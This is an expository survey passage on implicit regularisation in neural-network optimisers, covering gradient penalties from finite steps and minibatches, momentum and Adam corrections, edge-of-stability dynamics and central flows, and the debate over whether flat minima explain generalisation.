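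### Networks trained with different learning rates

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They kept the networks that fitted the training data perfectly, and measured the mean squared component of the gradient when each network reached its best test accuracy. Networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. They also lost less accuracy when random noise disturbed each weight in proportion to its size. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, showed the same relation between learning rate, gradient size and test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

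A larger learning rate also speeds up training, which by itself could produce smaller gradients. Barrett and Dherin therefore repeated the MNIST comparison after equal numbers of steps and after equal "physical time", the number of steps multiplied by $h$. After enough training, the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss was still smaller for larger learning rates.

Their claim about network size is weaker. They say the regularisation strength is proportional to $hm$, where $m$ is the number of parameters, and wider networks did have smaller mean squared gradients and higher test accuracy. But they define the penalty as an average over parameters, so the factor of $m$ in the strength cancels the $1/m$ in the average. The term added to the loss is just $\tfrac h4\|\nabla L\|^2$, and the derivation doesn't show that a larger network gets more regularisation.

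The learning rate affects training in other ways too, so Barrett and Dherin tested the penalty separately by training ResNet-18 with an explicit term $\mu\|\nabla L\|^2$. Test accuracy rose by more than 12%. They write that without a clear improvement, their explanation of why large learning rates help would have been in doubt. The experiment supports the idea that penalising gradients can improve generalisation. It can't show how much the implicit penalty contributes at an ordinary learning rate, because $\mu$ need not equal $h/4$.

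### What minibatches add

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to training on small batches. They divide the training set into $m$ batches with losses $L_0, \dots, L_{m-1}$ and use each batch once per epoch. To first order, an epoch moves the parameters by $-mh\nabla L$, as one large full-batch step would. At second order there is an additional movement,

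$$h^2\sum_j\sum_{k<j} H_j\nabla L_k,$$

because each batch's gradient depends on where the earlier batches have left the parameters ($H_j$ is the Hessian of $L_j$). Every ordering of the batches has a reverse. Averaging over all orderings therefore replaces the sum over earlier batches with half the sum over all other batches. Matching the result to a flow that runs for time $mh$ gives the modified loss

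$$L + \frac{h}{4m}\sum_k\|\nabla L_k\|^2 = L + \frac h4\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{h}{4m}\sum_k\|\nabla L_k - \nabla L\|^2.$$

The last term penalises differences between the gradients of different batches. Averaged over random batches of size $B$ from a much larger dataset, it is about $h/4B$ times the variance of the gradients of single examples. If this term dominates, the whole penalty depends on the learning rate and batch size only through $h/B$. This agrees with the well-known rule of thumb of scaling the learning rate and batch size together.

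The new term can be nonzero at a minimum of $L$. Suppose there are two examples, with losses $\tfrac32(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta+3)^2$, and each batch contains one of them. The average loss is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where the two gradients are $-3$ and $3$. Increasing $\theta$ slightly shrinks the first gradient faster than it enlarges the second, so the modified loss has its minimum at about $0.75h$. If the batch order is random, the parameter also ends its epochs there on average. When a model can fit every example exactly, however, all the individual gradients are zero at such a fit, so the new term is zero there too.

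The average hides a large effect of order. If the first example always comes first, the parameter ends each epoch near $-0.75h$; if it always comes second, near $2.25h$. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, found a modified loss that keeps track of the order. They noticed that matching a flow to the discrete steps fixes the correction only at the starting point $\theta_0$, so the correction may depend on $\theta_0$ elsewhere. For $n$ steps on given batches, with $L$ now the average loss over those batches, they obtain

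$$L + \frac{nh}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2 - \frac hn\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\nabla L_j(\theta)\cdot\sum_{k<j}\nabla L_k(\theta_0).$$

The last term favours parameters at which each batch's gradient points the same way as the gradients of earlier batches. For the two examples above, the formula gives the correct end point for each order. If all the batches are the same, the flow reduces to that of full-batch descent. Rosca and Deisenroth's analysis requires $nh$ to be small, but $n$ can be as low as two, while Smith and colleagues' analysis requires a whole epoch. Rosca and Deisenroth left experimental tests to later work, and used the same technique to write modified losses for two-player games.

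Smith and colleagues tested their version on a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32 images. The learning rate with the best test accuracy was 1/64, 16 times the rate with the best training accuracy. They then set the learning rate to 1/512 and added the minibatch penalty explicitly to the loss, with an adjustable number $c$ in place of $h$. The best value of $c$ was also 1/64. When they varied the learning rate with this penalty included, training and test accuracy both peaked at 1/256, so large steps had lost most of their advantage in test accuracy.

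This is a more convincing test than adding a penalty of arbitrary strength, because the theory predicts a specific relation between $c$ and $h$. Its success is also surprising, because the derivation assumes that $mh$ is small, but with 50,000 training images in batches of 32, a learning rate of 1/64 makes $mh$ about 24. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates. Their result suggests that the first-order penalty captures much of the benefit of large steps in this network, for reasons the proof does not cover.

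They also tested whether the random noise in minibatch gradients could explain the benefit instead. They used a variant of stochastic gradient descent that takes $n$ small steps on one batch before moving to the next. To first order, this has the same noise as a single step $n$ times as large, but the implicit penalty is $n$ times weaker. With a larger residual network and a separately tuned learning rate for each $n$, test accuracy fell from 93.5% at $n = 1$ to 88.8% at $n = 16$, even though training at $n = 16$ used 16 times as many updates. The strength of the noise is therefore not enough to explain the benefit.

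A more recent experiment tried to remove the variance term alone. In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify the nodes of a large graph of products, split at random into batches. They compared updating after each batch with adding up the batches' gradients and making a single update. Under the theory, only the first method penalises variance between batches. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the first method reached 77.7% test accuracy and the second 70.9%. With Adam, the scores were 83.2% and 83.0%, a difference within the error bars. Updating after each batch also means more updates per pass through the data, so faster optimisation may account for some of the gain.

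### Momentum and Adam

Most practical optimisers also use past gradients. *Heavy-ball momentum* adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous movement to each gradient step. In Adam, $\beta$ is the decay rate of the running average of the gradient, $\rho$ is the decay rate of the running average of the squared gradient, which appears in the denominator, and $\varepsilon$ is the small constant added there. Researchers report that some of the resulting corrections change sign in games. For full-batch minimisation of one loss, the corrections are as follows, where $\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

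| Optimiser | Term added to $L$ | Large gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $+\frac h4\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ | penalised |
| Heavy-ball momentum | $+\frac{h(1+\beta)}{4(1-\beta)^2}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ | penalised |
| Adam, $\varepsilon$ negligible, $\rho > \beta$ | $-\frac h2\left(\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} - \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\right)\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1$ | favoured |
| Adam, $\varepsilon$ negligible, $\beta > \rho$ | $+\frac h2\left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1$ | penalised |
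| Adam, $\varepsilon$ much larger than the squared gradients | $+\frac{h(1+\beta)}{4\sqrt\varepsilon(1-\beta)}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ | penalised |

Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*, find that the penalty with momentum is $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ times that of plain gradient descent, and they use this to explain momentum's higher test accuracy. At the common setting $\beta = 0.9$, the factor is 19 if both methods move the parameters at the same overall speed. At the same nominal $h$, momentum moves the parameters $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast, so for $\beta = 0.9$ the penalty is 190 times as strong.

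Most of the extra penalty comes from the age of the gradients. A gradient from $k$ steps ago belongs to a point that the parameters have since left, having moved by roughly $-\tfrac{kh}{1-\beta}\nabla L$. The old gradient is therefore about

$$\nabla L + \frac{kh}{1-\beta}H\nabla L,$$

and $H\nabla L$ is the same term that produced the penalty for a finite step. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, turned this reasoning into a general method for optimisers whose memory decays quickly. For momentum, memory contributes $\tfrac{h\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2}\|\nabla L\|^2$, and the finite step contributes a further $\tfrac{h}{4(1-\beta)}\|\nabla L\|^2$. At $\beta = 0.9$ the coefficients are $45h$ and $2.5h$. With minibatches, memory also penalises the variance between batches, though with a coefficient of only about $2.4h$.

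Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, prove a stronger result for full batches and sufficiently small steps. Once the velocity has settled to a value that depends only on the current position, heavy-ball momentum is exactly gradient descent on some modified loss. For least squares with largest Hessian eigenvalue $\lambda$, their series for that loss requires $h\lambda < (1-\sqrt\beta)^2$, about 0.0026 at $\beta = 0.9$. The optimiser remains stable for $h\lambda$ up to 3.8, so the penalty in the table describes only a small part of the stable range.

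*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) derives Adam's negative sign, which comes from the memory in the denominator. If a parameter's gradient has been shrinking, the running average of its square still exceeds its current square, and the parameter moves more slowly than it would without memory. If the gradient has been growing, the parameter moves faster. The memory in the numerator has the opposite effect, as in heavy-ball momentum, but $\rho$ is usually closer to 1 than $\beta$ is, so the denominator's effect is larger. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.999$, the coefficient of $\|\nabla L\|_1$ is $-990h$. Late in training, the gradients may become so small that $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator, and the sign turns positive.

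Cattaneo and colleagues trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. In a 50-layer residual network, raising $\rho$ increased gradient norms and lowered test accuracy, while raising $\beta$ had the opposite effect. Both results match the predicted signs, and the pattern was similar in convolutional networks and transformers. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain why Adam often generalises worse than stochastic gradient descent.

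The experiments cover only values of $\beta$ and $\rho$ that are not too far apart, because the loss spikes when $\rho$ is much larger than $\beta$, and a smooth flow is unlikely to describe such a run. The error bound also grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The sign of the correction alone does not explain why Adam often does better than stochastic gradient descent on transformers.

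Lion, a newer optimiser with memory, moves each parameter by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of an averaged gradient. Cattaneo and Shigida find that memory adds almost nothing to Lion's modified loss, because small changes in the average rarely change its sign. They find that AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, has the same negative term as Adam. They offer this difference as a partial explanation for reports that Lion generalises better than AdamW on many tasks.

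## How large steps limit curvature

The gradient penalty does not rank exact minima by sharpness, but gradient descent with learning rate $h$ normally cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds $2/h$. In neural networks trained this way, the sharpness often rises to about $2/h$ and stays there.

### The limit on a quadratic

On the loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, a gradient step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - h\lambda$. If $\lambda > 2/h$, this factor is below $-1$, so $\theta$ changes sign and grows at every step. A quadratic in many dimensions splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. With eigenvalues of 20 and 1, for example, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the component along the sharper direction by $-0.8$ at each step, and a learning rate of 0.11 multiplies it by $-1.2$. One eigenvalue above $2/h$ is therefore enough for divergence,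 unless the starting point has no component at all in that direction. (In a game, rotation can make steps of any size unstable, as in the $xy$ game.)

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss is nearly quadratic, so the same limit determines which minima are stable. In the model with loss $L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the sharpness at a minimum is $a^2 + b^2$. With $h = 0.5$ the limit is 4, so $(1, 1)$, with sharpness 2, is stable, and $(10, 0.1)$, with sharpness of about 100, is not. Starting from $(10, 0.11)$, two steps take $ab$ from 1.1 to more than 200. For positive $a$, the stable minima are those with $a$ between about 0.52 and 1.93, and the limit does not distinguish between them.

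This much is proved, but it does not show whether gradient descent will find a flatter minimum or diverge. It also gives no reason to expect the sharpness to get close to the limit.

### Sharpness during training

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reports experiments with full-batch training. In one, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but never reached the limit of 600. The paper calls this rise *progressive sharpening*.

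With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 during training. The parameters then oscillated along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then resumed falling, with many brief rises, rather than diverging, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit. This regime is called the *edge of stability*. In another run, the learning rate dropped from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit, which suggests that the larger steps had been keeping it down.

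The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, in a Transformer trained on text, and in standard networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy loss, which generalises the logistic loss to several classes, however, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training as the classifier's margins grow. Wide or shallow networks sharpen less. With minibatches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches still lower it.

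Smaller steps would avoid the edge of stability, but training would take many more of them. When a VGG network followed gradient flow on CIFAR-10, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2227.6. To remain stable along that path, gradient descent would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to finish. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the sharpness limit is 12.5, it finished in 329 steps.

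Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, most of them forms of momentum, at learning rates from $10^{-7}$ upwards. When they rescaled the learning rates to account for each optimiser's overall speed, the curves of sharpness against learning rate nearly coincided until each optimiser reached its own edge of stability. This suggests that the model and data determine how the sharpness rises, and that the optimiser determines where it stops. Lee and Lee add that sharpening does not always occur, since runs with low learning rates ended less sharp than they began. But every run had 200,000 steps, so the slowest runs covered only an early part of the training path, where sharpness often dips anyway.

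### What follows from the loss alone

Part of the pattern follows from an identity. Let $d_k$ be the movement in step $k$ and $c_k$ a weighted average of the curvature along that step, in the direction of movement. The loss then changes by exactly

$$L(\theta_{k+1}) - L(\theta_k) = -\tfrac12\|d_k\|^2\Big(\frac2h - c_k\Big),$$

so it falls when $c_k$ is below $2/h$ and rises when $c_k$ is above it. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, adds this up over the whole run. The left-hand sides sum to the total change in loss. If the loss stays bounded while the sum of the squared movements grows without limit, the average of $c_k$, weighted by $\|d_k\|^2$, must therefore approach $2/h$.

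The theorem does not show that training reaches the edge from any starting point, although Litman presents it as the reason this happens. It applies only if the parameters keep moving substantially, and it doesn't explain why they would. For example, on the quadratic $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ with $\lambda$ below $2/h$, gradient descent converges, the squared movements have a finite sum, and the curvature is $\lambda$ throughout. The curvature along a step can also be well below the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction.

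### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why gradient descent doesn't diverge at the edge. Let $\lambda(\theta)$ now be the sharpness at $\theta$ and $v$ the corresponding eigenvector of length 1. If the parameters are displaced from $\theta$ by $x$ along $v$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta + xv) \approx \nabla L(\theta) + x\lambda v + \tfrac12x^2\nabla\lambda(\theta).$$

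The middle term produces the oscillation. It changes sign whenever $x$ does, so its effects largely cancel from one step to the next. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. It depends on $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Each step therefore includes a small movement of $-\tfrac12hx^2\nabla\lambda$, which is a gradient step on the sharpness. This movement is larger when the oscillation is larger.

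Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/h$. In a simplified setting, Damian and colleagues obtain

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + hy_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + h\big(\alpha - \tfrac12\beta x_t^2\big).$$

Here $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla\lambda$ is the rate at which gradient flow raises the sharpness, and $\beta = \|\nabla\lambda\|^2$. While $x$ is small, progressive sharpening raises $y$, and once $y$ is positive, the oscillation grows. The sharpness starts to fall when $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$. After it drops below $2/h$, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle can begin again. In continuous time, these are the equations of a classic model of predator and prey populations. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles died down after a few repetitions, leaving a steady oscillation with $|x| = \sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$.

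The two-parameter model shows the same effect without the progressive sharpening. Finite steps bring $a^2$ and $b^2$ closer together, and repeatedly overshooting the curve $ab = 1$ prolongs this process. From $(2, 0.6)$, gradient flow leads to a minimum with sharpness 4.15. Gradient descent with $h = 0.5$ can't settle there, because its stability limit is 4. The error $|ab - 1|$ grows from 0.2 to 0.25 in five steps, then decays, and the parameters end at a minimum with sharpness of about 3.7. The sharpness doesn't rise again, because the gradient vanishes at the minimum. The parameters also stop well short of the flattest solution, because $a^2 - b^2$ stops changing once the oscillation ends.

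Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/h$. The proof assumes progressive sharpening, a single direction at the edge of stability, and bounds on the higher derivatives of the loss. These bounds failed in some of their experiments, especially those with logistic loss. The guarantee holds for on the order of $1/(h\sqrt\alpha)$ steps, which is too few to prove convergence.

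### Central flows

In most runs, several eigenvalues reach the edge. The oscillations then interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following them individually by modelling the average path. If the oscillation along one sharp direction has mean square $\sigma^2$, averaging the gradient over it gives the *central flow*

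$$\dot\theta = -\big(\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla\lambda\big).$$

Below the limit, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is gradient flow. At the limit, if gradient flow would raise the sharpness further, $\sigma^2$ equals $2\alpha/\beta$, the only value that keeps the sharpness constant. This matches the steady oscillation in the equations of Damian and colleagues. When several directions are at the limit, a matrix replaces $\sigma^2$. The central flow is equivalent to gradient flow constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most $2/h$. A larger learning rate therefore shrinks this region, as well as covering more of the path per step.

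This flow also explains how the loss can fall over time while often rising from one step to the next. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow. The actual parameters bounce between the walls of a valley, where the loss is higher than at their average position on the valley floor.

In tests on six architectures, including convolutional networks, Transformers and the sequence model Mamba, the central flow usually stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations. Because computing it takes a lot of computation, the tests used a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The central flow was less accurate with very large learning rates, large spikes in the gradient, or activation functions that are not smooth. It was also somewhat less accurate with cross-entropy than with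 squared error.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the modified flow of Barrett and Dherin, which penalises the squared gradient norm. It approximated gradient descent slightly better than gradient flow did below the limit, but it failed at the edge, where most of the discrepancy between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. The gradient penalty is therefore not the main reason that gradient descent departs from gradient flow in full-batch training with large steps.

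The derivation of the central flow relies on the observation that the sharpness stays near $2/h$. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, instead looks for a setting in which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. The loss consists of a steep valley plus a slope along it whose strength is a small number $\varepsilon$. The parameters cross the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over roughly $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and movement along the valley takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, these are roughly 100 and 10,000 steps. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the calculation yields the central flow, but Berthier describes the results as well-supported conjectures rather than theorems. The results also depend on the assumption that the limiting path stays in the stable part of the valley, which can fail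 in artificial examples.

Newer models retain some of the detail that the central flow averages out. In *Edge Flow* (2026), the size of the oscillation has its own equation and lags behind the sharpness. The model therefore reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the limit and then swings around it with decreasing amplitude. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives both the central flow and a more detailed *rod flow* from a single function of two successive positions. The rod flow follows the midpoint and separation of successive positions and averages only over the jumps across the valley, whereas the central flow also averages over the slower cycles in sharpness. The paper extends both flows to heavy-ball momentum and Adam, and in its experiments they follow the optimisers through the transition to the edge.

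### Limits for other optimisers

With heavy-ball momentum, the sharpness limit is $(2 + 2\beta)/h$, and the sharpness of trained networks also rises to this limit and levels off. At $\beta = 0.9$, momentum can settle at minima 19 times as sharp as plain gradient descent can at the same overall speed. However, its gradient penalty, which favours flatter minima, is also 19 times as strong.

Adam scales each parameter's step separately, and the sharpness levels off when measured with the same scaling. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to methods that measure the length of a step differently, such as spectral descent, on which the optimiser Muon is based. It defines a *generalised sharpness*, the largest value of $d^\top Hd$ over all movements $d$ of length 1 in the method's own measure, where $H$ is the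 Hessian. In a method that moves all parameters by equal amounts, the generalised sharpness levelled off near $2/h$ on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary sharpness stayed far below. The generalised sharpness is hard to compute for some of these methods, so many of the reported values are estimates that may be too low.

The edge is also less definite for these methods. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that learning rates above the limit cause divergence from almost every starting point on all quadratics with a minimum only if the measure of length comes from an inner product, as ordinary length does. Otherwise, there are quadratics on which descent still converges from some regions of starting points. In one two-parameter example, the usual limit is a learning rate of 4/3, but between 4/3 and 2 descent still converges from about a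 third of starting directions.

For most of these methods, the limit only excludes minima that are too sharp, but *normalised gradient descent* can reach the flattest ones. It divides the gradient by its length, so the user sets the length $s$ of each step in advance. In the two-parameter model, a normalised step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - s^2/(a^2+b^2)$. Ordinary gradient steps become tiny near a solution, so this difference stops shrinking, but normalised steps keep crossing the curve of solutions and reducing it. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (Josz, 2026) proves that the parameters converge to $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ from almost every start if the steps are small enough and shrink slowly enough. Step lengths proportional to $1/k^{1/4}$ at step $k$ shrink slowly enough because their squares have an infinite sum. The general theorem requires a quantity that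 normalised steps reduce near every solution that is not among the flattest. Josz finds such quantities for several functions of two or three variables.

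## Whether flatness explains generalisation

Large steps and small batches both tend to keep training away from the sharpest minima. This can explain generalisation only if flatter minima also do better on new data. The traditional argument that they do is that the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded crudely with little increase in the loss, so the model has a short description, and models with short descriptions tend to generalise. Another intuition is that moving from training data to new data shifts the loss surface slightly, which matters less where the surface is flat. Neither argument proves that flatter minima generalise better for the networks people use, and most of the support for the idea has come from experiments.

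### Small and large batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They then searched for the highest loss in a small box around each solution, where each weight $w_i$ could move by at most $0.001(|w_i| + 1)$, and recorded the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For a small enough box, this measure is closely related to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

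| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Rise in loss, small batch | Rise in loss, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
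| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Small batches gave flatter minima and better test accuracy on every network. Keskar and colleagues attributed this to gradient noise, which they thought pushes the parameters out of sharp basins but not flat ones. They also saved a copy of a network after each of 100 epochs of small-batch training and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs still ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy. Later copies ended at flatter minima with better accuracy, perhaps because small-batch training had already reached a flat region.

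But batch size changes many things at once, so these results don't show that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy. An appendix to the same paper contains evidence that it didn't. When Keskar and colleagues added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small ones, although the large-batch solution was still very sharp, with a rise in loss of 271. They concluded that augmentation had not cured the problem, but the result also means that a much sharper minimum can generalise at least as well as a flatter one. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) as showing that better choices of learning rate, training length and batch normalisation reduce the harm from moderately large batches.

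### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic problem. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(z, 0)$ for an input $z$. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$. The weights $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ of two successive layers therefore compute the same function as $(\alpha\theta_1, \theta_2/\alpha)$, just as $(1, 1)$ and $(4, \tfrac14)$ do in the model that predicts $abx$.

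Rescaling does change the curvature, dividing second derivatives within the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplying those within the second by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, curvature in the first layer becomes 100 times as large, while every prediction stays the same. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima of arbitrarily high sharpness. Rescaling can also increase the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) and a close variant of Keskar and colleagues' measure. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum does not help either, because that volume is infinite for every minimum they consider in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network.

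Changing the coordinates can also alter which of two minima is flatter. Suppose a loss has minima of equal curvature at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 8$. Writing $\theta = \eta^3$ and using $\eta$ as the parameter multiplies the curvature by 9 at the first minimum and by 144 at the second.

The objection shows that a good solution doesn't have to be flat, but it doesn't rule out a relation between flatness and generalisation among the minima that training actually reaches. Rescaling can also make good solutions sharp without making bad ones flat. In the $abx$ model, for example, no rescaling takes the sharpness of a perfect fit below 2. A defender of flatness can therefore respond by choosing a measure that rescaling doesn't affect.

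### Measures that ignore rescaling

*Adaptive sharpness* is such a measure. It lets each weight move in proportion to its own size, so a large weight moves further than a small one. For the $abx$ model, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights involved. At any solution with $a$ and $b$ positive, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} a^2b^2 & a^2b^2 \\ a^2b^2 & a^2b^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

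whose largest eigenvalue is 2. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(4, \tfrac14)$ are now equally sharp, as they should be.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites an earlier comparison by Jiang and colleagues of more than 40 measures, in which sharpness measures predicted generalisation best. The comparison used fairly simple convolutional networks and small datasets, and critics later objected that its method could hide cases where a measure failed.

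Andriushchenko and colleagues looked mainly at transformers. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, and asked whether sharper models had higher test errors, or at least whether the flattest models did well. Neither was true in any of their main tests:

- Among 56 image models trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative.
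- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, sharpness did not predict ImageNet error. On altered kinds of image, such as sketches, sharper models did better.
- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

The ImageNet models had not fitted their training data perfectly, which could have distorted the measure of sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter ones generalised better. But across all the ResNets, the rank correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure, which means that sharpness ordered 65% of pairs correctly, and $-0.36$ with another. For the transformers,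 the correlation fell as low as $-0.68$.

Sharpness probably reflects mostly the learning rate. Larger learning rates gave flatter models, and they often help when training a ResNet from scratch. When fine-tuning CLIP, however, they destroy pretrained features that help the model handle unusual images. The flatter CLIP models did worse, but probably not because they were flatter.

No single measure of sharpness suits all data, even in a simple model. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider a linear predictor whose weights are products $\beta_i = u_iv_i$, a parametrisation closely related to the squared one that makes gradient flow favour sparse solutions. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals $\max_i|\beta_i|$. The sum is a good guide to generalisation if the true predictor is sparse, and the maximum is a better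 guide if all its weights are of similar size. Choosing the right measure therefore requires some knowledge of the true predictor. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation, but the correlation may not hold for other collections of models.

### Penalising sharpness directly

Correlations are weaker evidence than interventions, and *sharpness-aware minimisation*, or SAM, is an intervention. As *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) describes it, SAM looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

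$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta).$$

In practice, each step moves a distance $\rho$ uphill along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Far from a minimum, the inner maximum is roughly $L + \rho\|\nabla L\|$, so SAM mostly penalises the gradient norm. At a minimum it is roughly $L + \tfrac12\rho^2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness.

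SAM improves test accuracy on many tasks, and this is probably the best practical evidence for flatness. It still doesn't show that lower sharpness is what helps. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a task that separates the two. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or $-1$, and the label is the product of the first two. Wen and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which SAM tends to minimise when it uses one example per batch. For a network $f$ that fits its $n$ training examples exactly, under squared error, the trace is

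$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2.$$

The formula contains only the training inputs, so a network's behaviour elsewhere affects the trace only if the architecture ties it to behaviour at those inputs. Wen and colleagues prove that in a two-layer ReLU network without biases, this connection is strong enough for all the flattest solutions to generalise, with an error of order $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors.

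If the first layer has biases, flat solutions need not generalise. Each input is a corner of a $d$-dimensional cube, and a neuron with a bias can separate one corner from all the others. A network can therefore give each training example its own neuron and output zero everywhere else. With $d = 30$ and $n = 100$, this network is right on at most 100 of about a billion possible inputs, yet it has the smallest trace any solution can have. Another network, with four active neurons, has the same trace and is right on every input.

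In experiments with these values of $d$ and $n$, SAM generalised perfectly when the network had no biases. When the network had biases, SAM reached a flatter minimum than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. The flattest solutions of a third architecture, which uses a simplified form of layer normalisation, also include both good and useless ones, but SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. SAM's success there must depend on something besides the sharpness it reaches.

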